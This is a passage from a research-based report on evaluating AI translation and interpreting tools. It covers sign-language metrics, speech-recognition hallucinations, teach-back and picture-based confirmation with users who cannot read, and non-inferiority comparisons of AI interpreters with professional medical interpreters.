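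Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which hides the error further. If 99 other sentences of the same length are perfect, the missing "not" lowers the score from 100 to 99.8.

BLEU is also a poor measure of whether a system is translating the signing. Ranum and colleagues hid the signers' hands in the weather videos, and three of the six systems kept about 80% of their BLEU scores. Some of the remaining score may be legitimate, since signers often mouth spoken words and their faces were still visible. But when the researchers hid both hands and face, the five systems trained without glosses still averaged 7.3 points. The best and worst of the six systems had differed by only 2.5 points on the original videos, so a gain of two or three points does not show that a system is better at interpreting signing.

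Weather forecasts repeat the same phrases, which helps a system guess. About 37% of the BLEU credit came from grammatical words such as "in" and "the", which often have no separate sign. Repetition between the training and test data also inflated the scores. BLEU averaged 52.5 for the 31 forecasts whose wording appeared exactly in the training data, and 21.4 for the rest.

A low score can be equally misleading. In *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation*, fluent Deaf signers scored only 19.8 BLEU on the isolated ASL clips, so a BLEU score is not the percentage of content translated correctly.

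### Six measures under controlled changes

Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues compared BLEU with five other measures in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2026). They used four systems that translate the German weather forecasts, and first had a language model reword each output without changing its meaning. The table gives the results for the strongest system. The G-Eval and GEMBA figures are averages across four language models acting as judges.

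| Measure | How it scores a translation | Original output | Reworded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words and runs of up to four words | 28.2 | 12.7 |
| ROUGE | Shared words in the same order | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| chrF | Shared runs of letters | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| BLEURT | A trained model compares the meaning with the reference | 0.597 | 0.604 |
| G-Eval (adequacy) | A language model grades it from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 3.76 |
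| GEMBA | A language model grades it from 0 to 100 | 75.5 | 76.8 |

The language-model judges handled rewording much better than BLEU, whose score fell by more than half. But the GEMBA grade for one system rose from 62.9 to 68.0, even though rewording a translation cannot make it more faithful to the signing. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that the judges give higher grades to text written by a language model. If so, a developer could raise a system's grade by having a language model polish its output, without improving how well it reads signs.

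In the second comparison, another language model sorted the outputs into four levels of invented content, from none to complete. Scores on all the measures fell as invention increased. BLEU fell most sharply, partly because it also penalised correct rewording. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and the language-model judges were too lenient with fluent sentences that were slightly wrong. For example, one forecast was for night frost in the southern half of the country, and a system translated this as severe frost in parts of the south. GEMBA gave the translation 75 out of 100, and 85 after rewording.

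Longer sentences scored lower on every measure, but the measures ranked the systems differently. One system came first or second on the word-overlap measures but third on BLEURT and the language-model grades.

Yazdani and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure. Their study had no human raters and covered only weather forecasts, so it shows how the measures disagree but not which one a Deaf signer would trust. None of the six measures uses the video, so if the reference translation misses something in the signing, a system that also misses it will score higher on every measure.

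### When the correction is in the mouthing

Some distinctions may be lost before any measure can score them. Wang and Bono (2026), in a different paper titled *Beyond BLEU*, studied a conversation in Japanese Sign Language in which two Deaf adults tried to agree on a sign for "anime". It took them seven attempts, including one in which a signer spelled the word on the fingers. They eventually used a regional hand sign for comics but changed the mouthing (the silent shaping of a spoken word) from "ma-n-ga" to "a-ni-me".

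Wang and Bono argue that end-to-end systems, which convert video to text without identifying individual signs, are likely to translate both versions as "manga". Hands move much more than mouths, so a system trained to match whole sentences may treat small mouth movements as noise. The system may also merge the turns of two people who sign at once.

The evidence for this prediction is limited. Wang and Bono examined how one existing model processed the video internally, but did not report that it mistranslated the exchange. They measured a correlation of 0.34 between the hand movements in the first and last attempts, and −0.17 between the mouth movements. They interpret this as the same sign with different mouthing, but a correlation of 0.34 is weak, so the hands also moved quite differently. The case shows that mouthing alone can distinguish two words, but not how often this happens.

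Even so, the failure would matter because it affects how the user corrects mistakes. Suppose a shop assistant reads "manga" on a screen and brings the wrong thing. The Deaf customer repeats the sign with clearer mouthing, but the screen shows "manga" again, and the shop assistant would reasonably take this as confirmation.

### Four tests with people

The tests proposed below build on this research. Each compares the system with a video of a skilled human signer, so that evaluators can tell a bad translation from a confusing question.

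**Comprehension questions** show whether viewers understood the message. Deaf viewers watch a message and answer questions that a human signer asks on video. They choose from pictures or signed answers, so the test doesn't measure their reading. Ranum and colleagues' automated version has two useful rules: every question includes a "not stated" option, and evaluators discard any question that people can answer without seeing the message.

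Suppose the message is "Your appointment is on Tuesday at nine. Do not eat beforehand." Twenty viewers see a human sign it, and twenty others see the avatar sign it.

| Question | Correct with the human signer | Correct with the avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Which day? | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| What time? | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| May you eat first? | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Although the avatar's average is 77%, 11 of 20 viewers missed the instruction not to eat, so evaluators should report each critical question separately. To test translation from signing to text, Deaf signers write questions about what they signed, and hearing people answer them from the system's text.

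**Minimal pairs**, which are pairs of messages that differ in only one marker, catch errors that general questions miss. When Ranum and colleagues tried their questions on pairs of English sentences with similar words but different meanings, 55.7% of the questions could still be answered correctly from the wrong sentence, because most details had not changed.

An avatar might sign YOU ALLERGIC PENICILLIN once as a question, with raised eyebrows, and once as a statement, without them. A Deaf viewer sees the two versions in random order among other messages and says each time whether it was a question. If the avatar never raises its eyebrows, viewers will call both versions statements and be right half the time. Evaluators should count a pair only when the viewer gets both versions right, so that the faulty avatar scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. A reasonable set has ten pairs each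 for questions, negation, mouthing and the direction of a verb in space, with a separate score for each. The same pairs, recorded by Deaf signers, can test whether software turns signing into the right text.

**Back-translation by Deaf interpreters** can reveal errors that nobody thought to ask about. An interpreter who hasn't seen the original watches the avatar and translates the message back, and a second person compares the result with the original. Skilled interpreters may understand unclear signing that a patient would not, so they should mark every place where they had to guess.

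The **task success** test covers both directions of a conversation. A Deaf and a hearing participant each get a different calendar and use the system to agree on an appointment. Evaluators check whether both write down the same date and time. In some rounds, they secretly ask the hearing participant to pretend to misunderstand a detail, to see whether the Deaf participant can correct it. They record who noticed each misunderstanding, how long the correction took and whether it worked.

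Tests should take place in conditions like those of real use. One person in Atwell and colleagues' survey described a friend with cancer who had to watch a hospital's video interpreter while in extreme pain. Tests of a hospital system should include people who are lying down or have a drip in one hand, since a system that works for someone sitting at a desk may fail to capture their signing.

### Choosing the raters

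The choice of raters affects the result as much as the questions do. For *SignGPT* (2026), a system that answers signed questions, 12 Deaf ASL users rated 1,000 samples. Three of them rated each sample, in random order and without knowing which system had produced the answer. These are good practices, but every rater was between 20 and 30 and had used ASL for at least ten years, so the ratings give little evidence of how older signers or people who learned to sign recently would rate the answers.

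Sign languages vary widely within a country. Tang and Piper cite research suggesting that Indonesia would have more than 500 named sign languages if every regional and urban variety had its own name. In some dialects, puffing out the cheeks while signing "lawyer" can change the meaning to "crazy", says the researcher Malihe Alikhani in Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community*. Raters who don't know the dialect could not spot a translation that confuses the two.

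For a national service, a workable panel might cover three regions, three age groups (18 to 35, 36 to 60 and over 60), and both early and late learners of the language. With two people for each combination, the panel would have 36 members. If one signer in ten can't follow a particular avatar, a random group of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them, compared with 2% for a random group of 36. Evaluators should report results for each region, age group and type of learner as well as the average, although two people per combination are too few to compare the combinations themselves. Fluent signers can best judge grammar, while newer signers can show whether the message is still clear to them.

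Finding these people takes effort. Atwell and colleagues contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups, and received 42 responses. They had to simplify their consent form for people less comfortable with writing, and acknowledge that a written survey may have affected understanding. Invitations, consent and instructions should therefore be in sign language, and Deaf clubs, schools and associations can reach people who don't use social media. Consent should also cover how long the organisation keeps the videos. Oncins (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars*, notes that facial expressions, gaze and body movements are biometric data, which European law treats as high-risk in many uses.

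### What Deaf people and their organisations want

Of the 42 people who answered Atwell and colleagues' survey, 21 were Deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing. Among the 33 Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 said developers should build sign-language technologies, one said they should not, and 11 chose "other", often to attach conditions. One wrote, "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes."

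The Deaf respondents' main worries were about who controls the technology. Seventeen of the 21 were concerned about hearing people making money from it, and 15 about how few deaf people lead or contribute to the work. Eleven worried about poor performance. More than 80% of both the Deaf and the hard-of-hearing respondents also saw greater availability of services as a benefit, which shows that someone can want the technology and still distrust the people building it. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent Deaf people worldwide, and the four researchers acknowledge that they are all hearing.

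Published research supports the complaint about involvement. *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle* (Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto, 2025) reviewed 111 papers on sign-language translation. Users helped define the problem in one paper, build the data in 22, develop the model in one and evaluate the results in 17. These users included interpreters and teachers, and the review lists Deaf people among the evaluators in only eight papers. The papers date from 2023 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

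Involving Deaf people only at the end limits what they can change. A Deaf rater can report that an avatar's eyebrows don't move, but the developers may have to collect new data to fix the problem if they trained the avatar on glosses. Deaf signers who help plan the data collection can ask for facial grammar to be included from the start.

Deaf organisations have raised related concerns for years. In a joint statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WFD and WASLI, 2018) objected to how public authorities were deciding where and when to use signing avatars. The British Deaf Association (2025) complains that governments and companies say signers will benefit from AI but have done little to engage with them. It wants a framework that protects both signers and British Sign Language.

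Cost is a particular worry. The European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) responds to companies that present avatars as a cheaper alternative to accredited interpreters, according to a summary by CNLSE, a Spanish sign-language centre. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* is about International Sign interpreting rather than AI, but its principle that deaf people have the right to choose their interpretation services would apply to avatars too.

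### Access where there is no interpreter

Developers argue that the realistic alternative to these systems is often no access at all. Ren and colleagues want their system to help in meetings, classrooms and public events that current technology doesn't serve. Nine people in Atwell and colleagues' survey described interpreter shortages or limited access. One said that high fees and a lack of interpreters had prevented them from getting services, as well as their hearing children when they were young. Another valued the independence that technology gives when no interpreter is available.

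This argument is strongest when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice, as in a station announcement where the platform number also appears as text. It is weaker for a diagnosis, where a wrong message may be worse than a delay. Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a Deaf lecturer whom Northeastern University interviewed, is cautiously optimistic about the technology but wants human interpreters in medical and legal settings.

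Critics reply that the technology may reduce the supply of interpreters. One survey respondent expected hearing people to become less willing to meet language needs because they would wrongly think "there's an app for that". A hospital can check for this by comparing how often it provided an interpreter on request before and after it bought an avatar system. If the rate fell from 90 of every 100 requests to 60, and interpreters had not become harder to find for some other reason, the system would be replacing them instead of filling gaps.

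The hospital should also compare the system with what Deaf patients would otherwise use, such as captions, written notes or a video call with an interpreter later that day. If patients who read well understand a written note better than the avatar, the note is safer for them. For patients who don't read well, the hospital needs comprehension results from similar patients before it can say that the avatar is better than waiting for an interpreter.

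## Confirming meaning with people who cannot read

Most checks on an AI interpreter give the user something to read, such as a transcript or a back-translation. Someone who cannot read can't use these checks, or read a written warning that the translation may contain errors. Text in the user's own language may not help either. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Beyond Language*, interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients use health services in the United States. They report that most of the interviewees' clients who had trouble reading could read neither English nor Spanish.

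Recorded speech helps people who cannot read only if they can play it. One helper made a flyer with pictures and a QR code that played the information in Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language, but many families did not know how to use the code. The language setting can also be wrong. Patients from Guatemala often ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to get, and then struggle to follow. A deployer should therefore ask new users to say a few sentences about their day before choosing a language.

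Written instructions also fail many people who can read. *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department* cites a study in which 32% of parents got a dose of acetaminophen wrong just after leaving the emergency department, even though they had an instruction sheet.

### Voice services in the field

Spoken services remove the need to read, but they can leave the user with no way to see what the system recorded. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) describe a phone agent that fills in enrolment forms by asking one question at a time. They are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with the Indian non-profit ARMMAN to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in care during and after pregnancy. More than half of the women in India's poorest fifth of households cannot read at all.

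Fixed rules check each answer, for example that a phone number has ten digits and a child's birth date is in the past. They catch impossible answers but not plausible wrong ones, such as a phone number with one wrong digit.

Dalmia and colleagues tested the agent on scripted answers that five women recorded at different speeds in quiet and noisy rooms. The language model they chose filled every field correctly from perfect transcripts, and 92.5% of fields correctly from the transcripts produced by the speech recogniser they chose. At that rate, a call that fills ten fields would average 0.75 wrong or missing answers.

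The mother may not hear about these errors, because the researchers graded the agent's replies partly on whether they avoided repeating the caller's answer. They acknowledge that wider use would need ways to confirm or correct what the system captured. The agent also ends the call if, after a few tries, it can't get a valid answer to certain questions, such as the caller's district. A woman with an accent the recogniser handles badly could lose her enrolment this way. The paper reports no pilot results, so it can't show how often mothers notice errors.

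*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), from the organisation Digital Green, describes farmers recording questions on cheap phones amid noise from wind, machinery and radios. If the system gets the crop, chemical or quantity wrong, the farmer receives advice on a question they never asked, with no warning. The only clue is an answer that doesn't fit, as when a Telugu speaker asked about ringworm and got an answer about heat.

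Relatives and agricultural advisers often help farmers use the app, but the microphone picks up their voices too. A sensible routine is for the farmer to ask the question alone and for the helper to listen to the read-back.

Helpers can also notice confusion that software would miss. One helper interviewed by Huang and colleagues watches for clients who seem lost and prompts them with "Remember you told me you had a question about this?" The interviews used storyboards of imagined AI tools, so they are better evidence of what helpers do now than of how patients would use such tools.

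### What speech recognition gets wrong

Speech recognition is much less accurate for people whose speech differs from the training data. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reviews research on dysarthria, a group of conditions that impair control of the speech muscles, and reports that word error rates often exceed 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones. For aphasia, earlier research cited in *AphaVoice* (2026) found rates of 20% to 60%, with a mean of 38%, or about four errors in a ten-word sentence.

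Many local languages lack recordings for training speech recognisers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes how teams collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build a recogniser for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. The recogniser became the best available at the time, but Gikuyu has no standardised writing system, so even a farmer who reads may have no agreed spelling to check a transcript against.

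Speech recognisers can also write words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, such as false mentions of violence or illness. After one speaker mentioned a rescuer arriving, Whisper added that a worker had "sustained critical shock".

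Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Long pauses predicted invented text more clearly than the diagnosis did, so anyone who stops to think could be affected. In December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from five other companies produced none for those 187, but the comparison favoured them because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed.

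Later tests show that the problem is neither solved nor limited to Whisper. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, three of them unrelated to Whisper, on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, on 21% to 44% of clips. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only recordings, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model.

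Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that a widely used version of Whisper wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of background room noise. Retraining cut this to one. The training data included noise that the model should ignore and synthetic speech containing the phrases it tended to invent, so it learned to tell noise from speech that contained those phrases. When a recording did contain them, the retrained model recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8%.

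Training a recogniser only to stay quiet can make it delete real speech. A Malay version trained with noise but without those phrases wrote words for just seven of the 42 clips, but it deleted all the speech in 58% of clips where someone repeated a word or phrase. A user who says "no, no, no" needs a recogniser that stays quiet when it should and still transcribes repeated words.

### Why "Is that right?" gets a yes

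The simplest spoken check is to read the message back and ask whether it is right. However, "okay", "yeah" and "yes" are among the words that speech recognisers most often insert when nobody has said them, according to Barański and colleagues. If a user hesitates after the question, the system might record the pause as agreement. This risk is inferred from recordings of earnings calls, but it is a good reason not to accept a lone "yes" for anything important.

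People also say yes when they don't mean it. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree, whatever the question, acquiescence, and it can be stronger when the person asking has more authority. One of the helpers in Huang and colleagues' study described patients who treat both the doctor and the translator as authorities, nod throughout the visit, and say afterwards that they didn't understand. Some families who sleep beside their babies tell the doctor they use a crib because they know it is the expected answer.

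Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured a related bias in 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. They were five times more likely to prefer it when the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator. Users may likewise say an interpreter app works well just to be polite.

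Suppose 10 of 100 read-backs are wrong, and users say yes to 98% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The system receives about 94 yeses, six of them to wrong read-backs. Asking users to confirm therefore reduces the error rate only from 10% of all read-backs to about 6% of the confirmed ones.

### Better ways to ask

A better check asks for an answer that would be different if the message were wrong. The following steps put the quickest checks first.

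1. Read back one item at a time. "Five millilitres, twice a day, for five days" invites a single yes to three facts. "I heard five days" lets the user object to one.
2. Offer a choice between answers that are both plausible, such as "Once a day, or twice a day?" Change the order from one question to the next, because someone who is unsure may repeat the last option.
3. Use pictures, objects and numbers. The user can point to a rising sun, fill a syringe to a line or hold up fingers. Some people who can't read words know numerals, but staff should check this first.
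4. Offer a replay with a single large button. Playing the user's own recording shows whether a relative or a tractor drowned them out. Only a read-back of the transcript shows what the system recognised.
5. Finish with teach-back on the whole plan.

Asking people to choose among several answers makes it harder to pass by guessing. Someone who agrees with everything passes any number of yes-or-no questions. Someone who guesses among three pictures has a one-in-three chance of passing one question and about a 4% chance of passing three in a row.

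On a basic phone, users can press a key instead of pointing. This avoids the speech recogniser, but a mistranslated question would still mislead the user. Dalmia and colleagues cite mixed evidence on keypads. In one study, users preferred them to poor speech recognition, but in another, people with and without good literacy completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than with a keypad.

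Evidence for pictures is also mixed. *Medication Adherence and the Role of Pictograms in Medication Counselling* describes a 127-person trial in Iran that found significantly better knowledge and adherence with pictograms. In a trial of illustrated medicine lists called PictureRx, adherence was not significantly better even though 99% of patients found the lists clear and easy to read, so satisfaction with a picture does not show that it works.

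### The evidence for teach-back

*Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health* describes the usual teach-back procedure. The clinician explains something simply, asks the patient to restate it, corrects any mistake and asks again until the patient has it right. The patient shouldn't feel tested, so a nurse might say, "I want to check that I explained this well. What will you do tonight?" If the task is physical, the patient demonstrates it, and this is called show-back.

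In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 198 caregivers to standard counselling or an additional session. The session took about five minutes on average and used a picture sheet, a demonstration with a dosing syringe, teach-back and show-back. Two or three days later, caregivers photographed a filled syringe at home.

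Of those who sent a photograph, 30.4% in the session group had measured the wrong dose, compared with 54.2% in the standard group. Most errors were small, and only 2.5% and 12.5%, respectively, were off by more than a tenth. The session group began with better health literacy, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gap in average error from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5.

In the standard group, 79.7% of caregivers who answered a survey gave the correct dose, but more than half of those who sent photographs had measured it incorrectly. Someone can know the correct dose and still fill the syringe to the wrong line, so people need to demonstrate the measurement as well as say the dose.

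*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It rates the evidence as moderate certainty for accurate dosing and low certainty for knowledge. The largest effect came from a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, in which 5.4% of caregivers in the intervention group made dosing errors of more than 20% with daily medicines, compared with 47.8% in the control group.

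In another trial, by Li and colleagues, 71% of caregivers taught with teach-back knew a safe dose, compared with 45% of the other caregivers. But these percentages cover only the people the researchers reached, who were 35 of 66 in the first group and 62 of 83 in the second. If everyone they missed had been wrong, the figures would be 38% and 34%.

Most of these trials combined teach-back with other measures, so the pictures or the syringe may account for some of the benefit. One trial came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back by adding it to visual guidance on how much toothpaste to use for a child. It found no significant further benefit.

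Results for adults vary too. *Teach-back*, an earlier review, found that 95% of studies reported benefits, but most measured learning immediately after teaching. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* tested the method on a telephone health line and found no overall effect on its secondary outcomes, such as callers' confidence, though it found weak signs that callers with poor health literacy benefited. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found better recall but lower satisfaction, and patients in one study found the method "condescending".

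The case for teach-back is strongest with medicine doses, where a misunderstanding is harmful and a demonstration is easy. Caregivers in the trial by Carroll and colleagues had to report their results through a phone app, so the trial is weaker evidence about people who can't read at all. It also tested teaching by people, and an AI interpreter adds a problem that doesn't arise when a person teaches in a shared language.

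### When the answer returns through the same interpreter

Suppose a nurse tells a Swahili-speaking mother, through an interpreter app, to give her son medicine at eight o'clock, twice a day. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from about sunrise, so "saa nane", literally "hour eight", means two o'clock. If the app translates "eight o'clock" word for word as "saa nane", the mother understands two o'clock. When she repeats "saa nane", the app translates it back as "eight o'clock", so the nurse hears what she expected and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

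Let m be the nurse's message, f the translation into Swahili and g the translation back into English. If the mother repeats what she heard, the nurse receives g(f(m)). Teach-back then passes whenever

g(f(m)) = m,

which can be true even if f(m) means something else to the mother. Back-translation and question tables have the same weakness.

A picture lets the mother answer without the app. If she points to the midday sun, the nurse can see the mistake. The request to point still goes through the app, but if the app garbles it, the mother will probably look puzzled or point at something irrelevant.

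Suppose the app mistranslates 20 of 1,000 instructions and, in 30% of those cases, makes a matching error when it translates the patient's spoken reply. Spoken teach-back then misses six of the 20 mistakes. If patients instead answer by pointing to a picture, and happen to choose the expected one in 5% of the mistranslated cases, the check misses only one. The numbers are invented, but the difference arises because the nurse sees the patient's choice directly, not through the app.

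### A full confirmation for a five-day medicine

In this invented visit, the nurse says, "Give Juma 5 millilitres at eight o'clock, twice a day, for five days. Keep going even if he seems better." The mother cannot read. The nurse has a syringe, some bottle caps, and cards showing sunrise, midday, sunset and the middle of the night. The nurse waits for the mother to answer before pointing at anything.

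| Item | What the nurse asks for | What the mother does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Fill the syringe for one dose | Fills it to the 5 ml line | Correct |
| How often | Once, twice or three times a day? | Holds up two fingers | Correct |
| When, in words | Say when you will give it | Says "saa nane", which the app translates as "eight o'clock" | Wrong, but sounds correct |
| When, in pictures | Choose the cards for those times | Chooses midday and the middle of the night | Error caught |
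| How long | Put down one cap for each day | Puts down five caps | Correct |
| If Juma seems better | Nothing | Nothing | Error missed |

When the mother chooses cards showing the wrong times, the nurse does not repeat "eight o'clock", because the AI interpreter would produce "saa nane" again. Instead, she points to sunrise and sunset and says, "When the sun comes up, and when it goes down." She then mixes the cards and asks again, and the mother chooses the right two. If the mother had chosen wrongly again, the nurse would have called a qualified interpreter.

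The nurse finishes with teach-back, and the mother says she will give 5 millilitres at sunrise and sunset for five days. Everything she says is correct, but the app had left out "Keep going even if he seems better", and nobody asked about it. On the third day Juma is playing again, so she stops the medicine and saves the rest for his sister.

The nurse would probably have caught this by asking about a situation: "On the third day, Juma is well and wants to play. What will you do with the medicine?" A mother who never heard the warning might well say she would stop giving it. The nurse can't ask about everything, so before the visit she should pick the one or two omissions that could do the most harm and prepare a question for each.

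## Comparing AI interpreters with professionals before use

A nurse may catch a mistranslated dose by asking a mother to fill a syringe, but before a hospital starts using an AI interpreter, it also needs to know how often the system will make such errors. The usual method is to compare the system with professional interpreters or translators. Professionals make errors too, so the comparison has to start with their errors.

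### How often human interpreters make errors

*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) analysed recordings of 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California. Coders who didn't know what kind of interpreter each visit had used checked 2,944 stretches of speech. Professional interpreters made errors in 25% of the stretches they interpreted in person and 23% of those they interpreted by video. Untrained helpers, mostly the patients' adult children, made errors in 54%.

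Visits averaged 27 errors, most of them harmless. Two doctors rated 7.1% of all errors, or about two per visit, as moderately or highly significant. In one of the worst, the doctor said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four hours, which could add up to 6 grams of acetaminophen a day.

Omissions made up 65% of the errors, but additions and substitutions were more often clinically significant. This matters for comparisons with AI because the strongest system in Ding's study made no minor omissions but more major errors of meaning than the interpreters did. A simple count of errors would favour that system even though the interpreters made fewer dangerous ones.

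The training of the professionals used for comparison also matters. Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012), in *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, studied 57 visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, of which 2% could have had clinical consequences. For professionals with less training, the figures were 33 errors and 12%. Multiplying these gives roughly one consequential error every four visits for the well-trained group and four per visit for the others. A vendor's claim that its product is "as good as a professional interpreter" means little unless the vendor says how much training those interpreters had.

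### How a non-inferiority test works

In the main test design, the AI system and professionals interpret the same material. Bilingual raters then score both versions without knowing which is which. Because the material is the same, a difficult line tends to lower both scores rather than only one.

Let D be the professionals' average score minus the system's. The evaluators choose a non-inferiority margin, Δ, before the test. This is the largest shortfall they will accept. A test on a sample can only estimate D, so they also calculate a confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If U is the upper end of that interval, the system passes when

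U < Δ.

Finding "no significant difference" is weaker evidence, because a small study can miss a large difference. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in scores between languages with plentiful training data and languages with little. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish equivalence and that a non-inferiority test would be needed, but their discussion still describes the two groups' results as "equivalent".

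Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, ran a non-inferiority test of an interpreter app their university in Houston had built. They wrote scripts for three ear, nose and throat visits, 33 lines in total, and two pairs of speakers recorded every line in English or Spanish. The app translated both recordings of each line, and two certified medical interpreters translated the same lines. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the audio from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

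The team set the margin at 0.30 points, about half the usual spread of such ratings and similar to margins in earlier studies. The clinicians also judged that a shift of 0.30 would begin to affect their confidence without changing the literal meaning. The table gives eight of the 12 results.

| Quality | Interpreters' average lead (D) | Upper limit (U) | Within 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
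| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

A "no" in the last column can mean that the system is clearly worse or that the result is inconclusive. The app was clearly worse on clarity, since a second analysis put the interpreters' lead between 0.39 and 0.63. On vocabulary, it missed the margin by only 0.02 and would have passed in the second analysis, where the upper limit was 0.29. Evaluators should therefore choose both the margin and the method of analysis in advance. The margin also affects the verdict. When Singh and colleagues tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on the first two visits, only terminology passed.

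An average can also hide rare but dangerous errors. Suppose the interpreters score 5 on every line, while the system scores 5 on 93 lines out of 100 and 1 on the other seven. The system averages 4.72, a shortfall of only 0.28. With enough lines, it would pass a 0.30 margin even though 7% of its lines got the lowest possible score. The comparison therefore needs a separate count of critical errors, with its own limit.

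The clinicians in the LingualAI study often disagreed in their ratings, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had no joint practice session, and only four rated the third visit, compared with eight for the first. Some may have recognised the app by its synthetic voice, which would probably have lowered its scores. But they heard finished clips, so the ratings don't reflect the app's average delay of 9.7 seconds per message.

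### Discharge instructions in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 instruction sheets that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. The sheets were divided into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, and each section was translated both ways into Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali. Other translators scored the translations without being told which version was which, and the same person always scored both versions of a sheet.

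One of their scales rated the severity of errors. The examples below are English renderings of the errors from the study's scoring guide.

| Score | Effect | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place | Check that the test tube is in the right place |
| 2 | Impairs care | Changes in sensation | Changes in poetry |
| 3 | Delays care | Call if there is limping | The word for "limping" is unintelligible |
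| 4 | Unclear effect | Lethargy | Excessive sleeping |
| 5 | No effect | Call the resident on call | "On call" is missing |

Martos and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically important.

| Language | Sections with an important error, AI | Sections, professional | Sheets with an important error, AI | Sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 28 of 34 | 13 of 34 |
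| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 30 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 33 of 34 | 11 of 34 |

The Spanish results show how demanding a non-inferiority test is. The professionals led by only 0.08 points on meaning, not a significant difference, but the system failed because the upper limit for that difference was 0.20, exactly the study's margin. It passed on the severity of errors. Ten sections of each version had important errors, but the AI's were spread over eight sheets and the professionals' over four. With only 34 sheets, that difference could be due to chance.

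A deployer needs an absolute limit on errors as well as a comparison with professionals. In the Chinese results, the professionals made an important error in 20 of the 34 sheets, so a system that matched them would still give most families a flawed sheet.

The hospital chose an older type of translation engine over a language model, partly because its technical leaders feared that a language model would invent content. Its staff had compared the two on only two sheets per language. They also tried adapting the engine with the hospital's own translated documents, but this improved only the Vietnamese translations. The translators who scored the results may have recognised some AI versions by their style. Differences between scorers also make comparisons across languages less reliable than comparisons within one language.

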